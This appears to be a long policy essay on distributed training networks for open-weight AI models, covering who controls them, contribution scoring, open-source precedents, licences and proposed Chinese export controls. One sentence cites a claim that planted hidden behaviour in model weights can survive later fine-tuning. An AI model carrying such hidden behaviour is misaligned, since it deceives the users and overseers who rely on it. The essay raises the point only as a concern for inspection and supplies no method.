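A base model that solves a problem 2% of the time would almost certainly solve it at least once in 256 attempts. Training that raises that rate to 60% makes the model far more useful, but the base model could already solve the problem. Yue and colleagues found that trained models solved more problems with one attempt, but their base models often solved more when both had many attempts. Training seemed to make the models favor familiar solutions and to make some rarer ones even less likely.

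One possible reason is that, under GRPO's formula, a group in which every attempt fails provides no training signal. If a base model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, only about 1.6% of groups of 16 attempts will contain a success.

Nvidia researchers argued the opposite in *ProRL*, also from 2025. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on a wider range of tasks, including logic puzzles. The trained model solved some puzzles that the starting model had failed on every attempt, and it generally improved most where the starting model had been weakest. On some mathematics tasks, though, the trained model could not solve a wider range of problems than before.

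Wen, Liu and colleagues questioned the measure later that year because a model given hundreds of attempts can reach the right number by faulty reasoning, especially on AIME, where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. When they counted only answers with correct reasoning, the trained models kept their advantage even with many attempts.

These findings can largely be reconciled. Short training on familiar mathematics may mostly make a model more reliable, while longer training on unfamiliar tasks can add abilities, perhaps by combining skills the model already has. That would be encouraging for distributed networks, because long runs need an enormous number of attempts, which many separate machines can generate. But none of these studies started with a weak base model and produced one that could compete at the frontier. When Alibaba released QwQ-32B, it credited the results to reinforcement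 learning on "robust foundation models pretrained on extensive world knowledge" (quoted in Willison, 2025, *QwQ-32B*).

A network can also add abilities by training its model on solutions from a stronger one. Yue and colleagues found that this kind of distillation taught models to solve problems they couldn't solve before, and the solutions in SYNTHETIC-2 were intended for this use. The network then depends on the developers of both the model it trains and the stronger model.

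### Fine-tuning on one machine

Most people who want to modify a model don't need a network of computers. They can use a method called LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. For a matrix of 5,120 by 5,120, which has about 26 million weights, LoRA might add two thin matrices of 5,120 by 16 and 16 by 5,120. Together these have about 164,000 weights, or 0.6% as many. In *QLoRA* (2023), Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues combined this method with storing the original weights in 4 bits each, and fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter model on one chip with 48 gigabytes of memory.

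Larger jobs can still be affordable for one organization. DeepSeek-V3's post-training took 5,000 chip-hours, which would cost $10,000 at DeepSeek's assumed rental price. An organization that does the work itself can also keep its data private and choose its own goals. For INTELLECT-2, by contrast, Prime Intellect chose the base model, problems and rewards, and contributors supplied computers.

A network is more useful when training needs a very large number of attempts. Jaghouar and colleagues expect generation to take up an even larger share of the work as models tackle harder problems, because correct attempts will be rarer. Someone who wants to train a large model on such problems might not be able to afford the chips, and volunteers' gaming cards could help. As in pretraining, they would have to compare this with pooling money to rent a cluster, but slow connections matter much less here.

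### What the network adds to a release

Training a released model further on a distributed network most helps people's freedom to modify it, but only for changes too large for them to make alone. It could also provide an alternative supplier for a specialized task. Hospitals could pool their computers to train a model like Miahi's if no lab offered what they needed. If the result were as good as a lab's service, it might push the lab to lower its price for that task, though INTELLECT-2 was too similar to its base to do so.

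The network doesn't make access more secure, because anyone who has downloaded the base model can already keep using it. It helps only partly with inspection. Prime Intellect published the problems it used for training and its training code, so outsiders can examine what it did to QwQ-32B, but Alibaba hasn't published the data behind the base model. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* points out that having a model's weights isn't enough to prove it contains no hidden behaviour, and that deliberately planted behaviour can survive later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It doesn't claim that Qwen contains any.

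Post-training also cannot produce the next generation of base models. A distributed network could keep an old base model useful for longer, but Prime Intellect's experience suggests that a lack of new ones would limit its progress. Jaghouar and colleagues concluded that larger gains would probably require better data or a better base model, and they suggested Alibaba's newly released Qwen3.

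## Who controls a distributed training network

A frontier lab decides by itself what to train, which data to use and who may use the result. In distributed training, people other than the organizer own the computers. This limits the organizer's power only if those people have a say in the decisions or can take the model elsewhere when they disagree. In the main runs so far, the organizing companies made nearly all the decisions.

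### Who decides what

The table shows who made the main decisions in three runs: Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-2, Covenant-72B, and Pluralis-8B, which ran on Pluralis's Agora system.

| Decision | INTELLECT-2 | Covenant-72B | Pluralis-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Prime Intellect, by choosing Alibaba's QwQ-32B | Covenant AI | Pluralis |
| Data | Prime Intellect | Covenant AI | Pluralis |
| Admission | Open to workers | Open to anyone with enough hardware | Pluralis's admission server |
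| Validation | Validators, under Prime Intellect's rules | A validator that scores each update | Pluralis, mainly by checking machines before they join |
| Rewards | Prime Intellect's rules penalize failed work | Tokens, based on the scores | Pluralis publishes a contribution score and ranking |
| Changes to software and settings | Prime Intellect | Covenant AI | Pluralis |
| Stopping | Prime Intellect | Covenant AI | Pluralis |
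| Release | Prime Intellect published the weights | Covenant AI published the weights | Pluralis, whose machines saved the checkpoints |
| Later use | Anyone with a copy | Anyone with a copy | Whoever Pluralis gives the full model to |

Two other runs had stricter entry rules. Lidin and colleagues describe INTELLECT-1 and Consilience 40B (from Nous Research's Psyche network) as whitelisted, meaning the organizers approved participants in advance.

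The organizers kept making decisions after training began. Covenant-72B had too few participants to reach its data target on the original schedule, so Covenant AI stopped reducing the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, for 13,500 steps. Pluralis set a schedule of 154,900 steps, enough to cover all 1.3 trillion tokens of its dataset, but ended the run after 60,000. Neither company's paper describes a contributor vote on these decisions, and contributors influenced the Covenant schedule only through the number who took part.

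### Who could join

Covenant AI let anyone register without asking permission, but few individuals could afford to take part. Each participant needed eight chips, and renting them for the run's 91 days would cost about $52,000 at the $3 per chip-hour that SemiAnalysis gives for the newer B300.

Pluralis had much lower hardware requirements but exercised much more control. A machine needed a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory, 80 gigabytes of RAM and a reasonably fast connection. Pluralis barred nearly all data-centre chips because it wanted to test its system on weaker machines. Every machine had to get a credential from a single server, the Authorizer. This server checked that the machine was running an unmodified copy of Pluralis's software and assigned it to a block of the model. Credentials expired quickly, so Pluralis could expel a machine by declining to renew its credential.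 Pluralis could also change the admission rules during the run.

The run had room for only 60 contributing machines at a time. Avraham and colleagues report that the Authorizer rejected 99.98% of 3.3 million requests, mostly because the run was full. That figure exaggerates how hard it was to get in, since the same machines sent repeated requests. The requests came from 612 internet addresses, 208 of which got in at least once.

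Pluralis calls the run permissionless, but it was so only in the loose sense that automatic rules approved each machine. These rules partly made up for the lack of a strong check on the machines' work. Snewin acknowledges that Pluralis used only a "weak" check of the software's integrity in an earlier run. A dishonest participant could save effort by sending random updates, so a network that admits strangers freely needs some way to measure what they contribute.

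### How Gauntlet scores contributions

Covenant-72B used a scoring system called Gauntlet. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, had already tried it on a model with 1.2 billion parameters, paying participants in tokens for the value of their updates. In each round of the Covenant run:

1. The participants trained on the data assigned to them and uploaded their updates.
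2. A validator made quick checks, for example that each participant was online and working from the current version of the model.
3. For some of the participants, the validator applied the update to the model and measured how much the loss fell on a small sample of text.
4. It compared the improvement on the participant's assigned data with the improvement on other data.
5. It combined these results with a rating from earlier rounds and selected up to 20 updates for the shared model.

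The main score is simple:

LossScore = loss before the update − loss after the update

An update that lowers the loss from 2.50 to 2.48 scores 0.02. If the same update lowers the loss by more, say 0.03, on text that the participant had no reason to train on, the participant may have copied someone else's work, so the validator gives the update a negative score. A rating carried over from earlier rounds, like a chess player's, keeps one lucky or unlucky sample from deciding the result. The system also scales the selected updates by their typical size before averaging them, so that nobody can dominate the model by sending an enormous one.

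On average, 24.4 participants submitted updates in each round, and the validator counted updates from 16.9 of them, leaving out about three in ten. It left out some updates that looked faulty or copied, and may have left out others because all 20 places were full.

These rules protect the model from cheats, but they also hold honest participants to Covenant AI's choices about what the model should learn. Participants could decide only whether to contribute. Someone who wanted to improve the model's medical knowledge might train on medical papers instead of the assigned web text. Their update would probably help less with the assigned text, so the validator would likely give it a lower score.

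### What tokens buy

Bittensor, the blockchain behind the Covenant run, is divided into subnets, each of which pays for a different kind of work. Token holders can lock up, or "stake", their tokens in support of a validator, and a validator with more stake has more influence over who gets paid. Participants with expensive servers have little reason to stay if the payments stop, so token holders can indirectly affect who takes part, though staking doesn't give them a vote on the training data.

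*Bittensor Protocol* (2025) analysed nearly two years of data from all active subnets and found that both stake and rewards were considerably concentrated. Stake strongly predicted what participants earned, while their performance scores had only a weak effect. The study came out before the Covenant paper and covers the whole network, so it doesn't show how Covenant AI's subnet divided its payments. Token accounts, called wallets, are also an imperfect measure of who has power, because one person can own several and an exchange can hold one for thousands of customers. Even so, these findings are hard to reconcile with the idea that an open network spreads influence widely.

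Whoever writes the payment rules also influences how participants behave. On Bittensor's Subnet 9, participants once competed to train the best model, and the winner took all the rewards. Quinque, Aboudib and colleagues (2025) write in *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* that this encouraged people to hoard their models. They designed a replacement in which participants train one model together and earn tokens in proportion to their work.

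### How many people supplied the computers

Covenant-72B's figure of at least 70 participants counts blockchain identities. The number of owners could be higher, because an identity can change hands, or lower, because one owner could register several. The count also doesn't show how evenly participants shared the work, and some brought more than the expected eight chips. Each round had places for only 20 updates, so a handful of data-centre operators could have supplied much of the computing power.

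Avraham and colleagues thank 176 operators, who ran the 330 machines that contributed to Pluralis-8B. The run was designed for consumer hardware, and the L40S was the only data-centre card Pluralis allowed. Its share of connected machines grew from 29% in late May to 35% in late June, when it was the most common card.

Pluralis probably supplied more than half of the computing power, and it also did the essential jobs. Only its machines ran the first and last blocks and calculated the averages that kept the copies of each block similar. Avraham and colleagues acknowledge that the run "was not decentralized" and say they want to build a system that needs no central organizer. Pluralis-8B is therefore good evidence that a company can train a model on strangers' computers, but not yet that a group of volunteers could do so on their own.

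### The dispute between Covenant AI and Bittensor

An organizer can also depend on someone else. Covenant AI left Bittensor in 2026, after the Covenant-72B run. BTC-ECHO's German cryptocurrency report *Schwere Vorwürfe gegen Bittensor* describes the accusations that Covenant AI's founder, Sam Dare, made as the company left. Dare said that Bittensor's decentralization was theatre and that its central promise was a lie. He accused Jacob Steeves, a co-founder of Bittensor and a co-author of the 2025 Gauntlet paper, of having far more control than the network's public image suggests.

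Covenant AI's complaints included suspended token payments to its subnets, the loss of its moderation rights, and token sales that put it under economic pressure during the conflict. According to BTC-ECHO, nobody had independently confirmed these complaints. On Bittensor's side, people close to Steeves announced a plan to tie subnet ownership more closely to locked tokens. BTC-ECHO suggests that the old ownership and control rules may have been inadequate, but the plan doesn't settle whether the accusations are true.

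If the claims are true, someone with influence over the payments could put pressure on a training run without touching the model. Bittensor's token fell by about 18% after the announcement, so participants who held their earnings in tokens lost money over a dispute they had no part in. But nobody could take back Covenant-72B, because Covenant AI had already published the weights.

### Leaving with a copy

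Defenders of these networks can reply that an organizer's control matters little if people are free to leave. Anyone who dislikes the organizer's decisions can fork the project, which means copying the code and the latest checkpoint (a saved version of the model) and continuing under their own rules. That possibility gives the organizer a reason to listen to participants even if none of them ever forks.

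This holds for Covenant-72B, since Covenant AI published intermediate checkpoints as well as the final one under the Apache licence. Suppose a group objects to the data that Covenant AI chose for the last 14.2 billion tokens. If it started from a checkpoint saved just before that stage, redoing the stage with different data would take

6 × (72.7 × 10⁹) × (14.2 × 10⁹) ≈ 6.2 × 10²¹ FLOP.

At the speed per chip estimated earlier for this run, that is about 3,800 chip-hours, or roughly $11,500 at $3 per chip-hour. A group that objected to the model's architecture would have to start again, which would cost about $900,000 at the same rate. The right to copy is therefore much more useful against an organizer's late decisions than against early ones.

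But this right comes from publishing the weights, regardless of who owned the computers. People who never contributed to Covenant-72B have it too, as does anyone who downloads DeepSeek-V3. Participants in a distributed run have the additional power to withdraw their machines before the model is finished.

Contributors' threat to leave is weak when others are waiting to take their place. Covenant AI set its rewards to attract slightly more participants than it had places for, and Pluralis had a queue. When many contributors to Pluralis-8B left at once around step 40,000, the training loss recovered within a few thousand steps. Pluralis had trained the model for the first 5,000 steps on only its own machines, so it could probably have continued, more slowly, without any contributors.

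The contributors could not have continued without Pluralis. They worked only on the five middle blocks, which contain 20 of the model's 32 layers. Even if all 176 operators had left and pooled everything they had, they would have lacked the first six layers, the last six, and the parts that turn text into numbers and back. Pluralis had machines in every block and saved the checkpoints. In this run, its machines together held the full weights, although Avraham and colleagues write that no single party ever has them.

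If Protocol Learning works as Pluralis intends, even the organizer won't have a complete copy of the model. This would remove Pluralis's advantage over the contributors, but it would also make forking impossible for everyone. Contributors who disagreed with a change in fees or access could withdraw their computers or sell their credentials, but they couldn't take the model with them. They would need enforceable rights inside the network, such as votes on its rules and software. If those votes depended on each person's computing power or tokens, the largest owners could still make the decisions.

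## Open-source software as a precedent

The right to copy a project and continue it without its leaders comes from open-source software, and both sides of the debate over AI models appeal to its history. The July 2026 letter from Nvidia, Microsoft and others begins with the programmers who challenged company control of code in the 1980s, and notes that open-source software now supports most of the internet. In *AI's Linux Moment* (2023), the Stanford computer scientist Chris Ré suggested that AI might be entering an age of widely used, long-lasting open models. Sceptics can reply that most personal computers still run Windows, and that Google kept control of Android even though anyone can download its code.

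### Linux and Apache

In the 1990s, many companies bought servers from firms such as Sun Microsystems, which sold its own version of the Unix operating system on its own hardware. Linux, which Linus Torvalds released in 1991, was free, worked much like Unix and ran on cheap standard PCs. Linux limited what Sun could charge, just as a cheap open model limits the price of a closed one. In 2005, Sun stopped charging for its operating system and began publishing the code.

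Linux also gave customers a realistic way to leave a supplier. Red Hat sells a supported version, and the CentOS project offered nearly the same system for free. Red Hat took over CentOS and announced in December 2020 that it would discontinue that free system. By June 2021, other developers had used the published code to release two replacements, AlmaLinux and Rocky Linux.

Linux did much less to weaken Microsoft's position on the desktop. The investment firm Activant Capital puts Linux at over 60% of servers but only 4% of personal computers, where Windows has 70%. A company can choose or write the programs for its own servers, but desktop users depend on programs that other people wrote for Windows.

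Casadesus-Masanell and Ghemawat (2006) modelled this kind of contest in *Dynamic Mixed Duopoly*. One system is free, a company sells the other for profit, and each becomes more valuable over time as people use it. Suppose Windows is worth $150 to a buyer and Linux is worth $100. Microsoft can charge up to $50. If it charges only $30, it keeps more users, developers keep writing programs for them, and next year the difference may have grown to $60. According to Datamation, the study's main conclusion was that neither system would drive out the other but Windows would stay dominant. The result is theoretical, but it shows how a free product can hold down a competitor's price for years without displacing it as market leader.

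Apache, a free program for running websites, limited companies' control over the web partly by following a shared standard. It descended from software written at the University of Illinois, and in 1995 a group of website operators began combining the fixes each had made to their own copies. Browsers and servers communicate through HTTP, a public protocol. A company that owned both the leading browser and the leading server could have added features that worked only between the two. Apache became the most popular server and followed the public protocol, so no company was in a position to do this.

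*Digital Dark Matter and the Economic Contribution of Apache* (Greenstein and Nagle, 2014) used a 1% sample of public web servers in the United States to estimate that official statistics missed software worth between $2 billion and $12 billion because Apache has no price. *Hidden Software and Veiled Value Creation* (Murciano-Goroff, Zhuo and Greenstein, 2021) found that over $4.5 billion was missed in this way among more than 200,000 organizations. These figures show that free software was valuable, but they don't measure how much more Microsoft or Sun would have charged without it.

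### Firefox

Internet Explorer had over 90% of the browser market in the early 2000s. Microsoft gave it away with Windows, so a free rival couldn't undercut it. But Microsoft neglected it, releasing no major new version between 2001 and 2006. Mozilla, a nonprofit that continued developing the code Netscape had published in 1998, released Firefox in November 2004. At its peak around 2009, Firefox had between a quarter and a third of the market.

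Firefox competed on quality and restored a shared standard. Once a fifth of a shop's visitors used it, a website that worked only in Internet Explorer would lose the shop too many customers. Developers had to follow public web standards, which made it easy for people to leave Microsoft's browser. Microsoft resumed regular releases, probably at least partly in response.

However, this check depended on Google, which provided most of Mozilla's revenue by paying to be the default search engine in Firefox. Google released its own browser, Chrome, in 2008, and it eventually overtook both Firefox and Internet Explorer. Chrome uses mostly open-source code, and Microsoft now builds its browser on that code, but Google employs most of the people who develop it. Firefox helped end Microsoft's dominance and made the market easier to enter, but Google then became dominant.

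### How Google made phone software free

Google earns most of its money from search advertising, so it wants phones to be cheap and to send searches to Google. Products that people use together, such as phones and search, are called complements. A company can profit by giving away a complement to its own product, even if this ruins the business of a rival that sells that complement.

Google bought the original developer of Android in 2005 and let manufacturers use the system without a fee, while Microsoft charged for Windows on phones. The European Commission's *Antitrust* (2018) describes what was at stake. In 2016, over 95% of searches on Android devices went to Google. On Windows Mobile devices, which came with Microsoft's Bing, the share was under 25%. Suppose a user's searches are worth $20 over the life of a phone. If the whole difference came from the operating system, each user on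 Android instead of Windows would bring Google at least $14 more, so Google could easily afford to give away software that Microsoft sold for $10. (Some people who bought Windows phones probably preferred Bing, so the real effect was smaller.)

In 2014, Microsoft stopped charging for Windows on phones, but it had few customers left and later abandoned the market. Apple was less exposed because it doesn't sell its phone system to other manufacturers. But Android gave those manufacturers a way to compete with the iPhone without developing their own operating system, and by 2018 it ran on about 80% of the world's smart mobile devices.

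Meta's stated reason for releasing Llama in 2024 resembled Google's strategy, since both companies gave away something that others sold. Giving a product away can be a very effective check on a rival because the sponsor doesn't need the product to pay for itself. But the sponsor has no reason to weaken its own position this way.

### Open code under Google's control

Android's published code covers the basic functions of a phone but leaves out Google's apps. One of these is the Play Store, which accounted for more than 90% of app downloads on Android devices. Manufacturers told the European Commission that they had to have it. To get it, they had to install Google's search app and browser and promise not to sell any device running a version of Android that Google hadn't approved.

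Amazon had made such a version, Fire OS. According to a July 2026 ruling by the Court of Justice of the European Union, *Judgment of the Court* (2026), six of the largest manufacturers refused to develop Fire OS devices because doing so would have broken their agreements with Google. Fire OS may also have failed for other reasons, such as its lack of the Play Store. Google was also widening the gap between the published code and its own programming interfaces, which many apps needed to work properly. Anyone could legally copy Android, but the copy was worth much less than Google's version.

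The Commission fined Google €4.34 billion in 2018 but did not object to the open-source model itself. In 2022, a lower EU court found errors in the Commission's analysis of payments to manufacturers that installed only Google's search app across a range of devices. The court annulled that part and cut the fine to €4.125 billion. On July 2, 2026, the Court of Justice of the European Union announced in *Google Android* (2026) that it had dismissed Google's final appeal. Google said the ruling ignored its investment in keeping Android open and free, and that it had changed its agreements after the 2018 decision, according to Business Standard's *Google loses EU top court battle over $4.7 bn Android antitrust fine*.

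Android still increased opportunities for some of Google's competitors, as the Commission accepted in court. Open code was therefore a real check on Microsoft but a weak one on Google. An open-weight model could likewise be a weak check on its developer if customers came to need tools or services that only the developer could provide.

### Elastic and the cloud companies

The company Elastic develops Elasticsearch, a program for searching large collections of data. It published the code under the Apache licence, which lets anyone use the software commercially. Under that licence, Amazon began selling Elasticsearch as a cloud service in 2015, and it could offer the service to companies that already rented its machines. Elastic was paying for much of the development while competing with a far larger company that sold the software.

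In January 2021, Elastic announced new licences for future versions of its software. Companies selling the software as a service would need a separate agreement or have to publish the code for their entire service. Amazon responded by copying the last version under the old licence and continuing it as OpenSearch. Two database companies also adopted similar terms, MongoDB in 2018 and Redis in 2024. After Redis made the change, developers from Amazon, Google and other companies continued its older code as Valkey. Elastic and Redis later added an open-source licence again.

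Users in these cases could still leave the company and keep the old code, because a company can't withdraw it by changing the licence on new versions. But the companies best able to take over a large project were often the big cloud companies whose behaviour had prompted the change. Moonshot included a similar restriction in Kimi K3's licence from the start.

Amazon's programmers could start improving OpenSearch immediately, but someone who copies K3 would probably have to pay for a new training run to get a better base model.

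### Code and weights compared

| | Open-source software | Released weights | Does distributed training help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution | People add small pieces of code to a shared project | People adapt their own copies, and one developer usually pays for the next base model | Yes, people can contribute computing time |
| Repair | Programmers can read the code and correct a mistake | Nobody can read the weights as instructions | No |
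| Later versions | Copyleft licences can keep modified versions open | Most licences allow closed versions, and a new base model needn't contain the old one | Only if contributors obtain rights to later models |
| Running costs | Often very low | High for the largest models | No |

The first row lists the most serious problem for the comparison. In *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* (2026), Yoav Artzi, a Cornell professor who also works for Google DeepMind, points out that open-source software grows through contributed labour. Training a model also requires a lot of expensive hardware and electricity, so someone has to pay a much larger bill.

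Companies such as Intel and Red Hat employ many of Linux's main developers, so it isn't mainly the work of unpaid volunteers. But each company can pay for a small part, and the work is useful immediately. A programmer who spends a day fixing the code for a printer makes that printer work for every Linux user. By contrast, someone who lends one chip for a day supplies about one part in 111,000 of the pretraining that DeepSeek-V3 needed, which is almost no use unless thousands of others join and the run produces a good model.

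The improvements people make to released models are also hard to combine. Alibaba can't add all the derivatives of Qwen to its next model the way Torvalds adds patches to Linux. Developers can average the weights of models that share a base, but a change that makes one model better at law may make another worse at mathematics. Averaging generally fails if the models started from different random weights.

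Hazy Research (2025), Ré's group at Stanford, reported that open models were catching up with closed ones, after lagging far behind when Ré first wrote about the "Linux moment". This supports his prediction that open models would become important. But companies such as Meta and DeepSeek produced most of that progress by paying for new models, so the catch-up is weaker evidence that AI can grow as Linux did.

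Artzi adds that if Chinese developers trained their models on the outputs of American ones, those open models depended partly on money that closed labs had spent. He notes that people disagree about how much distillation took place. The July 2026 letter describes distillation as part of a long tradition of building on existing technology. Open-source programmers did copy ideas from commercial products, and Linux imitated Unix. But if an open model needs to learn from a closed one, it can't fully replace the lab it is supposed to check.

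### Whether distributed training supplies the missing contributions

Distributed training is meant to let people make small contributions to a base model. Pluralis let the owner of a single gaming GPU train one block of a model. Covenant AI's Gauntlet system tested participants' updates, somewhat as a programmer tests a patch before accepting it.

The resemblance is limited because the participants contribute computing power and have little opportunity to contribute ideas. A Linux programmer can write support for a device that nobody else has thought about, and can still use it if the maintainers reject it. Under Gauntlet, participants had to use the data that Covenant AI had chosen.

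People also have different reasons to contribute to open-source software and to distributed training. Artzi observes that many programmers gain experience and a better résumé from open-source work. Lending a graphics card teaches its owner much less, which is one reason networks such as Covenant's pay contributors in tokens. Distributed training spreads the cost among more people, but the loss of efficiency makes the total somewhat higher.

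### Reading and repairing a model

In April 2014, researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a flaw in the open-source program OpenSSL that let attackers read passwords and other secrets from a server's memory. OpenSSL did not check whether a message was as long as the sender claimed. Programmers could find the faulty lines, add the missing check and confirm that it worked.

The July 2026 letter argues that open models can become safer in the same way because more people can test and improve them. Caleb Withers, of the Center for a New American Security, qualified this comparison in *Response to NTIA Request for Comment* (2024), a submission to the US government. He agreed that access to the weights allows closer research, but wrote that nobody can read weights like code or isolate a particular bug in them. Even after researchers have described a weakness, they may have no reliable way to remove it.

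*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) reports the related warning that nobody can repair released weights centrally. The same is true of software that people run on their own machines, but a company installs the Heartbleed fix because the flaw endangers its own data. A criminal who wants a model's help with an attack has no reason to install a version that refuses.

David Siegel, a co-founder of the investment firm Two Sigma, defends the comparison with software in Fortune (2026). He accepts that a research paper only describes a capability, while a released model is the capability itself. But he argues that a scientific result could also be dangerous, and that governments don't classify physics for that reason. The United States does classify information on nuclear weapons design, however, which weakens his example. The example of physics supports openness as the normal rule,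 but it also suggests that governments may make exceptions for the most dangerous capabilities.

Distributed training doesn't help with this, because it leaves the weights as hard to read as before.

### Licences and the next version

The Linux kernel uses a copyleft licence, which requires anyone who distributes a modified version to publish its source code on the same terms. Thousands of people hold rights to parts of the code, so no single company can close the project. Not every open-source success has depended on copyleft, since Apache's permissive licence lets companies keep their changes private. But copyleft protects Linux against a sponsor that wants to build a closed successor from everyone's work.

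*The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) notes that the terms for AI models vary widely. Many popular open models have permissive licences. A company can fine-tune Covenant-72B, for example, and sell the result as a closed service.

Even a strict copyleft licence would do less to keep future models open than it does for Linux. Each new version of Linux contains code from the last, so the old licence still applies. If Alibaba trains a new base model from random weights, it isn't modifying the old one, so the old licence wouldn't cover the new model. As the owner of the old model, Alibaba also wouldn't have to follow the licence it gave to others. Copyleft relies on copyright, and courts have not settled whether copyright protects weights.

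A distributed network could give contributors a contractual right to future models. If many people held such rights, it would be harder for the organizer to do what Meta did after Llama. But this would require an agreement as well as a way to train, and Covenant-72B's participants had no such right to Covenant AI's next model.

### Running costs and the ease of switching

A small website could run Apache on an ordinary PC, so the price of server software could fall almost to zero. But a model as large as Kimi K3 costs so much to run that most users will depend on a company to host it, as many users of Elasticsearch do. Spreading the training over more computers wouldn't make the finished model cheaper to run.

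A new open model can, though, win customers much faster than Linux could win desktop users, because switching is easier. A company that left Windows often had to replace its programs and retrain its staff, while one that uses an AI model through a common interface can often send the same text to another model and test the answers.

Closed labs could make it harder for customers to switch by connecting their models to each customer's files and software in ways that no other provider supports. Shared protocols can prevent this, as HTTP did for the web. The technology publisher O'Reilly cites the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting AI applications to tools and data. Anthropic created it, and a foundation linked to the Linux Foundation now looks after it. Such a protocol makes it easier for customers to leave a lab, whether their next model is open or closed.

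## Whether the supply of open weights will last

Easy switching helps customers only while there is a good open model to switch to. Each new one depends on a company paying to train it and then publishing the weights. During 2026, Meta and Alibaba kept their best models closed, China proposed export controls on its most advanced AI technology, and the United States restricted the overseas chips that some Chinese developers use for training. Other companies kept publishing strong models, so the supply of open models may be ending, or companies may only be releasing fewer of their best ones.

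### What a developer gets in return

In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) describes what Chinese companies gain by giving their weights away. Startups learned from DeepSeek's success in January 2025 that an open release attracts attention, which helps them raise money and hire. People who build on Qwen may buy other services from Alibaba's cloud business. Publishing weights also helps companies that are short of chips. Such a company would struggle to serve millions of users while training its next model, but other companies can serve the current model once its weights are public.

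The Chinese government also benefits from open releases, which put Chinese technology into products around the world, may improve people's opinion of the country, and challenge the American labs' high prices.

Most of these rewards matter less as a company's models improve. If a developer could earn $50 million by selling exclusive access to a model, or $80 million in cloud business by publishing it, it would do better to publish. But if its next model could earn $400 million through exclusive access, publishing would have to bring in five times as much cloud business as before to match that. Publicity is also worth less to a company that is already well known. A developer in this position would probably close its best model first and go on publishing the others.

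Nvidia's motive is more durable. It sells more chips when more people run good models, whoever trained them, so it has no obvious reason to stop publishing its own models as they improve. But the frontier labs also buy its chips, and Nvidia has little to gain from ruining those labs.

### What Meta and Alibaba held back

Meta now decides model by model whether to release open weights. It launched Muse Spark as a closed model in April 2026 and released Muse Glimmer with open weights in August, when Mark Zuckerberg also called for lower American barriers to open models. Meta still wants the freedom to publish weights, but while it published its best work with Llama 3.1, it no longer does so.

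Alibaba's decision matters more because most new derivatives are built on its models. In November 2026, the journalists Ding and Anderson reported that it had unveiled the latest edition of its flagship Qwen model without releasing the weights. Alibaba had already offered Qwen3-Max only through its own service, so this wasn't a complete change of policy, but it confirms that the company doesn't feel obliged to publish the weights of its strongest model.

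Most Qwen users might not notice at first that Alibaba's flagship model is closed, because small models account for most downloads and Alibaba can keep publishing those. It can also train them on the flagship's answers. The closed flagship most hurts people who wanted to run the full model on their own machines, and hosting companies that would have competed with Alibaba to sell access to it.

### The companies still publishing

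Several Chinese developers continued to release leading models. Moonshot published Kimi K3 in July, though the licence lets Moonshot demand payment from large hosts. Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3 in August after carrying out security reviews and warning organizations about weaknesses in their systems. DeepSeek released another open model in October.

Nvidia also continues to publish open models, and other American and European companies have reasons to do the same. Mistral has published open models for years alongside its paid services. Thinking Machines, an American startup, sells a service for fine-tuning open models, so it benefits when good ones exist. OpenAI released gpt-oss in 2025, which lets it reach people who insist on running their own model, but it keeps its main product, its stronger models, closed.

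These companies make it unlikely that open weights will disappear altogether. They give less assurance that open models will stay near the frontier, because most of the strongest ones are Chinese and depend on decisions by the Chinese government.

### What Announcement 48 would restrict

Since 2001, China has kept a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. According to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), the government added algorithms in 2020, when the first Trump administration was threatening to ban TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it. The 2025 revision added battery manufacturing, which CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export [July 2025]* interprets as a sign that China was confident of its lead in that industry.

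By July 2026, China was reportedly discussing export controls on AI models. TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* described the talks only about a week after Moonshot unveiled K3. On October 16, the Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology issued Announcement No. 48, which proposes adding 40 technologies to China's technology export catalogue. Of these, 23 concern AI. According to *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), an analysis by the Beijing law firm JT&N, the ministries would ban the export of six of the AI technologies and require a licence for the other 17.

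One of the 17 covers the core technology of large models, including their weights, source code and architecture. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), by another law firm, lists three thresholds. A company would need a licence if its model meets any one of them:

- training compute of at least 1e26 FLOP;
- at least 2 trillion parameters;
- a place in the global top 10 for certain capabilities at the time of export.

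The compute threshold would not have affected any Chinese model released by October 20. ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology, cites Epoch AI's estimate that the largest used about 2e25 FLOP, a fifth of that amount. Mixture-of-experts models are especially unlikely to reach it. The name of Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, for example, indicates 2.4 trillion parameters, of which 95 billion are active for each token. By the usual rule, reaching the threshold would take

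10²⁶ ÷ (6 × 95 × 10⁹) ≈ 175 trillion tokens,

almost ten times the 18 trillion that Alibaba used for Qwen2.5.

The parameter threshold is much easier to reach because it also counts idle parameters. ChinaTalk found four Chinese models above 2 trillion parameters, including Kimi K3 and two versions of Qwen3.8. DeepSeek and Z.ai had models near or above 1 trillion, so their next models might pass the threshold. A developer could stay just below it, since developers choose how many parameters their models have.

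Nobody can be sure which models would count as the global top 10. The draft allows for rankings by overall performance, specialized abilities, safety, training efficiency or worldwide use, and it doesn't name an organization to do the ranking. Ranking by use is awkward for open models because developers publish weights partly to get more people to use them, and a small, cheap model could become a restricted technology if it became popular.

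A smaller model could also fall under the controls because of its training data. The ministries would ban exports of models that are trained on "core data", China's most sensitive legal category of data, and offered as a service. Models trained on less sensitive "important data" would need a licence unless that data makes up no more than 0.1% of the total and the developer meets several other conditions.

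### Publishing and selling access under the draft

The same model would face different rules depending on how people abroad use it. The table follows the ministry's explanation, which appears in full in IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026).

| How a developer offers a restricted model abroad | What the draft would require |
|---|---|
| Access through an API, app, website or online service | No licence |
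| A lightweight version on the user's own device | No licence |
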